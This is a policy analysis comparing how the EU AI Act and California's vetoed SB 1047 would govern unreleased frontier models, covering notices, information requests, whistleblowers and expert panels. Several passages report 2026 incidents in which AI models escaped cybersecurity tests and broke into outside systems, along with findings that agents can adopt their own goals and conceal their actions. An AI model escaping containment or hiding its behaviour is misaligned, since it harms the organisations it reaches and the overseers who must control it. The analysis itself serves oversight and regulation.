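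SB 1047 would have treated a limited release much like internal use. Developers would have had to meet its conditions before making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", so a single paying customer was enough to trigger them. Outside testers who only evaluated the model would not have triggered them, but testers who also used it for their own work probably would have. General release would have added almost no new duties, because the assessment, the safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk already applied, and the yearly statements began with commercial use.

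Where a developer offers its model makes a bigger difference. Suppose a developer offers a powerful model to American customers for six months and blocks European users. On the narrow reading, it has to do little more than notify the EU during that time. The model could still help someone attack a European hospital, since an attacker doesn't have to be in Europe.

Article 2(1)(c) closes part of this gap by applying the Act to AI systems run from outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with staff in its EU offices, who use them. However, the clause mentions only systems, so using it to apply the duties for models takes a further argument. The AI Office would also have to find out that the output had come from an unreleased model. Published weights are simpler, because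 a provider that lets anyone download them has also made the model available in the EU, unless it blocks access from there.

SB 1047 defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, without mentioning location. Read literally, the bill covered labs in Paris and Beijing as well as San Francisco. In practice, a company with no business in California could have disputed the state's authority over it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, could not have avoided the bill by releasing a model elsewhere first.

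### The summer 2026 incidents

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity test. Anthropic's model was also being tested when it reached three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

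The exclusion in Article 2(8) is clearest for testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. The definitions support this, because placing on the market and putting into service both require someone to supply the model or system, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

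A Commission official gave Euronews a different account on condition of anonymity. The official said the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

This position is hard to find in the text of the Act. It also fits poorly with what the Commission had told Soares three weeks earlier, that the duties begin with pre-training. It would not help the AI Office prevent anything, because the Office would have to wait for the escape before it could act.

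Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes these tests under the Act as temporary and held outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, although it adds that the Act never defines real-world conditions in general terms. A test that reaches real companies by accident fits this description poorly, so it gives the Commission a weak basis for intervening.

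*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may be moving towards a better argument, since this one relies on the duty to manage risks throughout a model's life and doesn't require treating an escape as a product launch.

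Its strength will depend on which models were involved. In a report quoted by Andrš, OpenAI gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model it used only internally, which suggests that other models played some part. If one of them was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) would not protect that model. For the research model, the Commission would need something like Pistillo's argument about internal use, but even Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment is probably exempt. The case might then depend on whether OpenAI's staff in Europe were already using the model for ordinary work when the test took place.

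Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident but failed to report an earlier one in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report, so it evidently thinks that at least this duty can apply during testing.

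Outside the Commission, opinion is divided. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. But he described the power to restrict or recall dangerous models as applying to those "placed on the EU market", which does not settle the disputed case. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation.

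SB 1047 would have been clearer on this point, though not especially strict. Its conditions for internal use and release did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", and a cybersecurity test is an evaluation. The Attorney General could have argued that a test is not reasonable if it lets the model reach other companies. The duties that began before training would have applied either way. Huxiu cites an investigation by safety experts which found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol and checked whether it allowed training to continue in that situation.

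The developers might also have had to report the incidents within 72 hours. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, and both descriptions fit. But the definition also required that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Breaking into a site that hosts AI models is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a developer could have argued that the incident revealed a risk without increasing it.

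The models would also have had to cross both of the bill's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, which is not certain for any of them. SB 1047 would have required nothing of their developers if the models fell short, however capable they were.

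## Getting notices and documents from developers

Until a developer releases a model, almost everything outsiders know about it comes from the developer. The AI Office receives some of this information automatically and has to ask for the rest. The same would have been true of the Attorney General under SB 1047, except that developers could have redacted the copies they sent automatically.

### What providers send the AI Office unasked

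The two-week notification should arrive first, often before training begins, because companies reserve computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to show that the model meets the compute threshold, but not to cover what the model can do, how the provider will test it or when it will be released.

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, but it first has to find out that the model exists. In November, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, according to Uuk. They want the EU to be able to check what companies claim about compute and test results. Outsiders can't easily check either. The Commission has to publish a list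 of models with systemic risk, but in September it declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports.

The Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, calls for two more documents from its signatories. A safety framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. A model report applies the framework to one model and includes test results and the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

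Signatories must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before they place the model on the market. They then have five business days to give the AI Office a copy. A provider that takes all the time allowed leaves the Office about a week to read the framework before release.

The model report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A provider can submit it up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider immediately hands over an interim report. The interim report must explain why the provider decided to go ahead and how the model changes the overall risks, but the detailed risk analysis can follow. The Office may therefore know the provider's conclusions on launch day but be unable to check them.

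Signatories must send both documents to the Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. This is more than companies usually disclose, but the Code gives the Office no set period to review a report before launch. The Code's deadlines also apply only to signatories. Meta, which has not signed, has the same legal duties under Article 55 as its competitors, but the Office would have to ask it for documents that signatories have promised to send.

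Providers must publish a summary of a model's training data by the time the model reaches the EU market (Slaughter and May, *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*). An AI Office official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including this mandatory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office could not yet fine anyone, but companies that hesitate to share a public summary of their training data are unlikely to volunteer worrying safety test results.

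The Code also turns the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into days. The deadline for a first report runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

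The signatory then has to update the Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines are reasonable, but the signatory decides whether an incident qualifies. After OpenAI's silence about RubyGems, the Office can't assume that it hears about every incident.

### Complaints and whistleblowers in the EU

The AI Office can also get information from people the provider doesn't control. The European Commission opened three channels when enforcement began: a complaint tool for AI systems, a route for companies that build on someone else's model, and a whistleblower tool. Two of the three require complainants to give their names, and the Office keeps case files for ten years after closing them, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

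The complaints channel for companies that build on a model will probably produce little information about unreleased models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits complaints to those against providers that have already placed the model on the EU market. A complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission promises confidentiality, but if a case reaches preliminary findings, the accused provider can see the documents cited in them, with business secrets removed. A start-up may hesitate to give evidence against the company whose model its whole product runs on.

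The whistleblower tool is more promising because employees know about models before release and can use it to report anonymously. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements. But that protection works through the national laws of member states, and most of the people who could warn the Office about a frontier model work in the United States. The protection would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer found out about the report.

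### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, the Commission relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. EU institutions wanted information about, and access to, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, and presented the offer as a way to help Europe's institutions and utilities defend themselves. Both accounts come from *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.

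Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". In the meantime, officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for information and to make the model available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

The Commission's powers would not take effect for another two months, so it could do nothing to a company that refused. One company gave the Commission access to its model because it saw an advantage in doing so.

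People used "access" to mean different things in this episode, and the Commission's new powers cover only some of them. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 and access for its own evaluations under Article 92. Nothing in the AI Act obliges a company to let European hospitals or power companies use a model to find security flaws in their own systems. If Anthropic refused to allow that today, the Commission could again only ask. Even for documents, the Commission could use its formal powers only if the Act already applied to the model, and whether it applies to an unreleased model is disputed.

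### How a formal request works

Article 91 lets the Commission demand any documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A provider therefore has to supply that information even if it has never written it down.

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the AI Office to begin with a structured dialogue but doesn't require it. The Office will usually have talked to the company already, because the Commission prefers to start with informal technical dialogues. On 31 July, two days before it could compel an answer, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

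A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also prompt a request. The provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline for responding to requests under Article 91. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure for model evaluations and fines, gives providers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings but sets no minimum for Article 91 requests. In an emergency the Commission could presumably demand a document within days, as long as a court would consider the deadline proportionate. A court would probably reject a deadline that short for thousands of pages.

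A provider that intentionally or negligently gives a wrong answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same ceiling for infringements of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a company that lies to avoid a fine for an infringement risks one just as large. Christoph notes that the Office can also evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

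The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. In EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. A company can be penalised for ignoring a decision but can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, although it can be fined for giving a misleading reply to one.

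The AI Act makes no such distinction. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine, so ignoring a request is itself a breach of the law.

The Commission nevertheless seems to be following the older practice. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can send a second request if a company doesn't respond, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The label "simple" probably indicates how the Commission means to proceed, without limiting what it may do. But a provider fined after a single "simple" request would have a decent argument that the label had misled it, so in practice the Commission may have committed itself to asking twice before imposing a fine.

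### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen described two lines of questioning to Euractiv.

One set of questions, about safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

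The other questions were about copyright and transparency. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. The formal requests to these companies came after informal contact had failed, as the Commission had said they would.

Sources disagree about what the figure of 30 covers. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which reports on an interview by the German news agency dpa, applies it to all requests, on both copyright and safety. Mätzler's account may explain the difference, since he says providers of systemic-risk models receive additional questions beyond the general ones. Either way, the number that received safety questions is smaller and isn't public. Virkkunen initially named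 no companies but confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

Sending 30 formal requests in the first month is a respectable start for such a small office and suggests that the Commission will use Article 91 routinely. However, the reported questions mostly concern companies' general practices and what they do after release. None concerns the test results of a model about to be released, which the Office would need to prevent a dangerous launch.

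The Commission later contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again about the summer's incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The date of this follow-up is uncertain. Stanciuc places it in October, but Uuk's newsletter presented it as news on 24 November. On 14 October, Euronews linked the Commission's requests to the incidents, but the topics Virkkunen listed then, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in the August letters. Some of the October coverage may therefore have treated the August requests as new.

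In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies, Stanciuc reports. The Commission can request information without opening formal proceedings, and by 6 December, 104 days after the first requests, it had not opened any against either company. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, was therefore right only in a loose sense to describe the AI Office as investigating them. Because both companies answered, the Commission has yet to show what it would do if a frontier developer refused.

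### What California would have received

The Attorney General would have received the safety and security protocol first. Developers could have redacted it only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, according to the California Legislature. Those grounds could easily have covered the parts an enforcer would most want to read, such as how the developer tests whether a model can help make a weapon.

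The bill set no conditions on asking for the full protocol and exempted the document from the state's public records law, so the Attorney General could have routinely asked every developer for it.

The rule on changes was weaker because a developer that materially modified its protocol had 30 days to send the new version to the Attorney General. It could have loosened its safety tests and released the model the next day, and the Attorney General might not have found out for a month.

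Next would have come the statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to include:

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the developer's own assessment;
- the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent those harms;
- how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests behind the statement.

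This is roughly what an EU model report contains, but it is shorter and a named executive vouches for it. The bill gave the Attorney General no express right to see the developer's test records. The Attorney General could probably have issued an investigative subpoena, as heads of California departments generally can, but a company can resist one in court.

From 2026 the Attorney General would also have received a redacted report from each yearly audit, and the full version on request. The AI Act has no equivalent to these reports, which would have given California one regular source of information that the developer did not write.

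SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or of facts that gave them reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. The EU's Code allows two days longer for stolen model weights. But the bill counted only incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm, whereas the EU's definition covers a single death or a serious injury. California would have learned sooner about the first signs of a catastrophe, but the EU should learn about more of the ordinary harm that often precedes one.

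SB 1047's rules for computing clusters would also have provided an independent check on whether a developer was training a covered model, because cluster operators would have had to give the Attorney General their customer records on request. November's open letter calls on the EU to build this kind of verification. The check would not have worked for a company that trained in its own data centre, because that company would have been its own cluster operator.

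California's main weakness was the penalty for withholding or misstating information, and the EU is much stronger on this point. The bill's large civil penalties applied to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that filed a late or vague compliance statement would usually have risked no more than a court order to comply, and perhaps the state's legal costs. The bill banned false or materially misleading statements about the protocol only where they also violated other state law.

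### Whistleblowers under SB 1047

SB 1047's whistleblower rules were among its best provisions for early warning. They would have barred developers from using contracts or threats to stop employees from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against employees who did. An employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's main rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the developer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

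SB 1047's whistleblower protection would have covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who used it and share the reports with directors every quarter. The Attorney General could have published a complaint, without its confidential parts, if that served the public interest. Such publicity might have done more than the courts to slow a release.

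Documents rarely contain the most useful facts. A safety protocol would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff noticed abnormal communications in May and let training continue, but one of those employees could have. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, SB 1047 would have protected the people best placed to give a warning. However, it would have protected them only if they went to state officials, not if they called Brussels.

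### Who would have read the filings

SB 1047 would have sent these documents to the Attorney General, but it did not create a unit to receive them or require anyone to read them. If eight developers had each had one covered model, the office would have received eight protocols, eight compliance statements and eight audit reports a year, plus updates and incident reports, few enough for one lawyer to read.

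Noticing what is wrong with the documents is harder. A lawyer can see that a developer didn't run a test it had promised, but is unlikely to see that a test was too easy to reveal anything. Without the Frontier Model Division, the Attorney General would have depended heavily on auditors, who would have had to list any non-compliance they found, and on whistleblowers, who could have pointed out the relevant pages.

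SB 53 suggests that legislators came to see this as a problem, or at least saw no special reason to send reports to the Attorney General first. A year after the veto, they had the state's Office of Emergency Services receive incident reports and left the Attorney General to bring any lawsuits.

The AI Office, by contrast, can give such documents to the technical staff of its AI Safety unit.

### What would be in hand before release

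| Information | AI Office | Attorney General under SB 1047 (from the bill's text) |
|---|---|---|
| That a very large model is coming | Within two weeks of the provider knowing | Before training |
| The developer's safety plan | At least a week before release, unredacted, from signatories of the Code | Before training, redacted; full copy on request |
| The case for releasing the model | By release day, or up to three weeks later with an interim report | Within 30 days after release or first internal use |
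| Incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, from signatories | Within 72 hours |
| An outside audit | None required | Yearly from 2026, redacted; full copy on request |
| Anything else | Formal request, with fines for wrong answers | Probably by subpoena |

In the earlier example, a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model able to help someone attack a power grid. The AI Office would know that the model existed and might have the company's general framework. It probably wouldn't have the results of the tests that revealed the danger, because the model report wouldn't be due yet. It could demand those results under Article 91, but only if it had a reason to ask now and the Commission is right that the duties apply before release.

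California might have known more by this point, because the deadline for the compliance statement could run from first internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. If another developer's staff had used a covered model for ordinary work for that long before release, the Attorney General would have had a signed assessment of the model's dangers about five months before the public could use it. A developer that went straight from testing to release would not have had to submit the statement until a month after launch.

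Neither law requires a developer to announce a release date. The AI Office can ask for one in its regular meetings with providers, and most will probably answer. The Attorney General would have had no such meetings without choosing to set them up, and might well have learned of the release from the news.

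## Outside experts: the scientific panel and the Board of Frontier Models

If a developer's documents arrive late or omit the worst test results, an enforcer depends on others to spot the danger. The AI Act gives this task to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally warn the AI Office about a particular model. SB 1047 would also have put outsiders on its nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but only to approve general rules and guidance.

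### Who sits on the scientific panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and sets quotas by nationality. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have between one and three members, as long as a qualified candidate applies. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else.

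Quotas like these could have kept out some of the best people, since much of the leading research on frontier models takes place in the United States and Britain. The Commission limited this effect by filling nearly all the foreign seats. Its list of members includes 11 people from outside the 30 countries, among them two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and a Chinese national. Every EU country has at least one member and seven have three, while Liechtenstein has none.

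The best-known member is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Most members are academics, and the rest work for independent research groups, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. Their fields include capability testing, risk assessment, cyber offence, the security of providers' own systems and compute measurement. The panel also has biosecurity specialists, such as Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. These specialists could be particularly useful to the AI Office, whose technical staff are strongest in cybersecurity.

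The Commission took applications for the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed and two months before enforcement began. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on risks from AI, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian specialist in AI policy, as vice-chair.

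During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The rules don't expressly ban owning shares in a provider, and they don't exclude former employees. At least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Allowing former employees probably helps on balance, because people who have worked inside a frontier developer know what its public documents tend to leave out.

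The rules do less to keep the panel independent of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members and formally appoints the chair. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's scientific adviser, was still listed among the panel's 60 members in November, so he may have to vote on whether to send an alert to his own office. A single vote will rarely matter, and there is no sign that the Commission has tried to influence the panel. But the AI Office could easily discourage an unwelcome alert if it wanted to.

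### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue an alert on two grounds: it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second could apply, for example, when a model has passed the compute threshold and its provider has not notified the Commission. This second ground requires no evidence of danger, and outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from public information, so it is a useful check on a system that otherwise relies on providers to report their own models.

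Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets out what happens next.

More than half of all members must approve the alert, so it needs 31 votes out of 60, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing. If this applied to alerts, the threshold would be much easier to reach.

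The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider. The requirement also makes an alert hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few activists. But most members have no special knowledge of any given danger. If the panel's biosecurity specialists concluded that a model could help someone make a pathogen more transmissible, they would have to persuade more than two dozen colleagues in other fields, some of whom work on law or ethics.

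The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it. The Office has two weeks to process the alert, counted from when it receives a complete one. It can ask for more information at any time before deciding, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. If the Office asks a question on day 13 and gets a reply on day 20, its decision is due on day 34. The Implementing Regulation doesn't limit how many times the Office can ask for more information.

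The Office then decides whether to request documents, evaluate the model or seek measures from the provider. Before doing any of these in response to an alert, it has to inform the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, but it doesn't need the AI Board's consent. The AI Board expects to meet next in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), but nothing in the Implementing Regulation ties the duty to a meeting, so a written notice should be enough.

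If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The Implementing Regulation does not require the Office to explain why, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for documents. The panel can't appeal, but it could presumably send a second alert with better evidence, which would start another two-week period.

An alert adds little to the Commission's legal powers. The Commission sent its first requests for information in August without a known alert, and could do the same for any other model the Act covers. An alert is useful mainly because it forces a decision. An office with 38 people in its AI Safety unit can leave a vague concern unaddressed for months. Once 31 experts have put that concern in writing, officials have to act on it or close the file, and few would want to have closed the file on a model that later helped cause a citywide blackout.

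### What the panel could base an alert on

Panel membership doesn't give access to unreleased models. This is only a moderate handicap for models already on the market, because members can test them through the provider's service or by downloading any published weights, and can compare their results with the provider's claims. They can also read the provider's published safety reports and other researchers' work.

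Members would have much less evidence before a model is released. They could extrapolate from the company's previous model or rely on what it has announced about the next one, and either might justify a suspicion that the new model will pass the compute threshold. Showing a concrete, identifiable risk would be much harder, because the most important evidence would be test results that only the developer has.

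The panel can request such results through a separate procedure. A rapporteur (the member in charge of a particular task) makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to assess a complete request, and can again pause this period by asking for more information. If it agrees, the Commission can send the provider a formal request under Article 91.

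Panel members who start an alert on their own initiative might not have a rapporteur. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, so it could delay a request for documents before the panel voted on it.

Even when the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see them, for a limited time and after promising in writing to use them only for the stated purpose. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would therefore have to come from members who hadn't seen the evidence. The rapporteur could presumably describe the conclusions in general terms, but a sceptical member would have to trust that summary or vote no. The AI Office, which would have the documents itself, might also doubt that the alert added anything.

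Thematic hearings are easier to arrange. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence for an alert. However, the Commission has to publish the participants and conclusions, so an employee worried about an unreleased model is unlikely to attend. They could use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool instead, but the report would go to the Office and might never reach the panel.

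Some members may know more than the panel's procedures would allow them to find out. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, and both organisations have tested models before their release. But outside testers usually sign confidentiality agreements, so a member who saw something alarming during such a test might be unable to warn the rest of the panel. A member with a personal contract to do the testing might have to leave the panel.

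The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio, shows what experts can do without special access. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel assessed the Hugging Face breach and found that three conditions for losing control of an AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It also warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control.

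This is the kind of analysis an overstretched regulator needs, but it appeared on 21 September, about two months after the breach. The most serious concern it raised was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. That concern applies to the whole industry, but a qualified alert has to be about a model, so the EU panel could issue one based on such a finding only if it had evidence that a specific model was affected.

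The two grounds for an alert in Article 90 don't mention release, so the panel could send one about a model still in testing. Such an alert would probably need a leak, a public incident or the company's own admission. The Office would then face the dispute over whether the Act's duties apply before a model reaches the market.

### The panel's first six months

The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to the European Commission's announcement that enforcement was beginning. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, after the summer's incidents. The agenda covered loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors) and "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why). According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the members that the Commission's first requests for information had asked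 providers whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions after that meeting to the follow-up requests that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The Office must have sent these requests between 9 October and 25 November, when the Commission published that account. This is the panel's first known contribution to enforcement, and it seems a sensible use of its time, because experts who know how such tests work are more likely to ask about failures a company hasn't mentioned. But the Implementing Regulation gives the panel access only to information obtained at its own request, so members who helped write the questions have no right to see the answers.

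The members first met in person on 23 November, nearly six months after their appointment and almost four months after enforcement began. They were still deciding what to work on. The AI Office told them about its enforcement work so far and where it needed scientific help, and invited them to suggest topics. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

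The panel had issued no publicly known alert by early December. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none, and neither does its account of the AI Board's meeting five days earlier, at which Ó hÉigeartaigh briefed the member states on the panel. An alert could have gone unpublished, because the secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but the Implementing Regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents it must publish. However, the panel was apparently still scoping its work, which it would probably have finished before sending its first alert.

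The AI Office already knew about the summer's incidents and was questioning both companies, so an alert from the panel would have told it little. The lack of one therefore isn't evidence that the panel is timid. Its willingness to issue alerts won't really be tested until it is worried about a model and the Office isn't.

### The Board of Frontier Models

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the Governor would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate:

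- a member of the open-source community;
- a member of the AI industry;
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- an expert in AI safety;
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, and the bill set no requirements for their background.

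The Board would have approved or rejected the compute thresholds, audit rules and guidance that GovOps had to issue every year. If Newsom had signed the bill, the Board would now have been in place for 11 months, and the first rules would be due in less than four weeks, on 1 January 2027.

The bill gave the Board no power to investigate a developer, issue a warning or see a particular model. Developers' filings went to the Attorney General, who had no duty to share them. Like the public, Board members could have read the redacted protocols and audit reports that developers had to publish. The provision allowing the Attorney General to pass whistleblowers' complaints to the Governor did not mention the Board.

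A Board member who heard something alarming could still have written to the Attorney General. A letter from the state's expert on nuclear weapons would have carried some weight, but the Attorney General would have had no duty or deadline to answer it. The member might also have had little to report, because the bill's whistleblower protection did not cover employees who confided in the Board.

Under the June 2024 draft that the Assembly privacy committee analysed, the five-member Board would have directly supervised the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have told it about dangerous models. Legislators later added four seats, three of them for experts in weapons, AI safety and critical infrastructure. The final bill therefore had a better-qualified Board but no longer gave it that staff.

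### Warnings, rules and conflicts of interest

The EU panel is clearly a better source of warnings, though it has difficulty getting evidence. If a panel member learned that a model about to be released could help someone attack a power grid, they could use a set procedure to warn the AI Office, which would have a deadline for its decision. The Californian Board would have had a seat for the relevant specialist, but no such procedure.

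The Board would have had more say over rules than the scientific panel has, because GovOps could not have ignored the Board. The panel can advise the AI Office on how to test models and which ones carry systemic risk, and can help develop benchmarks and templates, but the Office may ignore its advice. If the Board had insisted that auditors check whether developers ran the tests promised in their protocols, every developer of a covered model would have faced that check each year, including those whose models had raised no concern.

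The Board's influence would have had limits. It could have refused to approve GovOps' draft rules but couldn't have written its own, and a refusal would have left the old rules in place, including the original compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither GovOps nor the Board could have removed the $100 million cost threshold, so neither could have extended the law to dangerous models that cost less to train. The EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about a cheap general-purpose model, and the Commission can then designate it as having systemic risk. Under SB 1047, developers would only have had to "consider" GovOps' guidance, although a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care might well have asked why it had ignored the state's advice.

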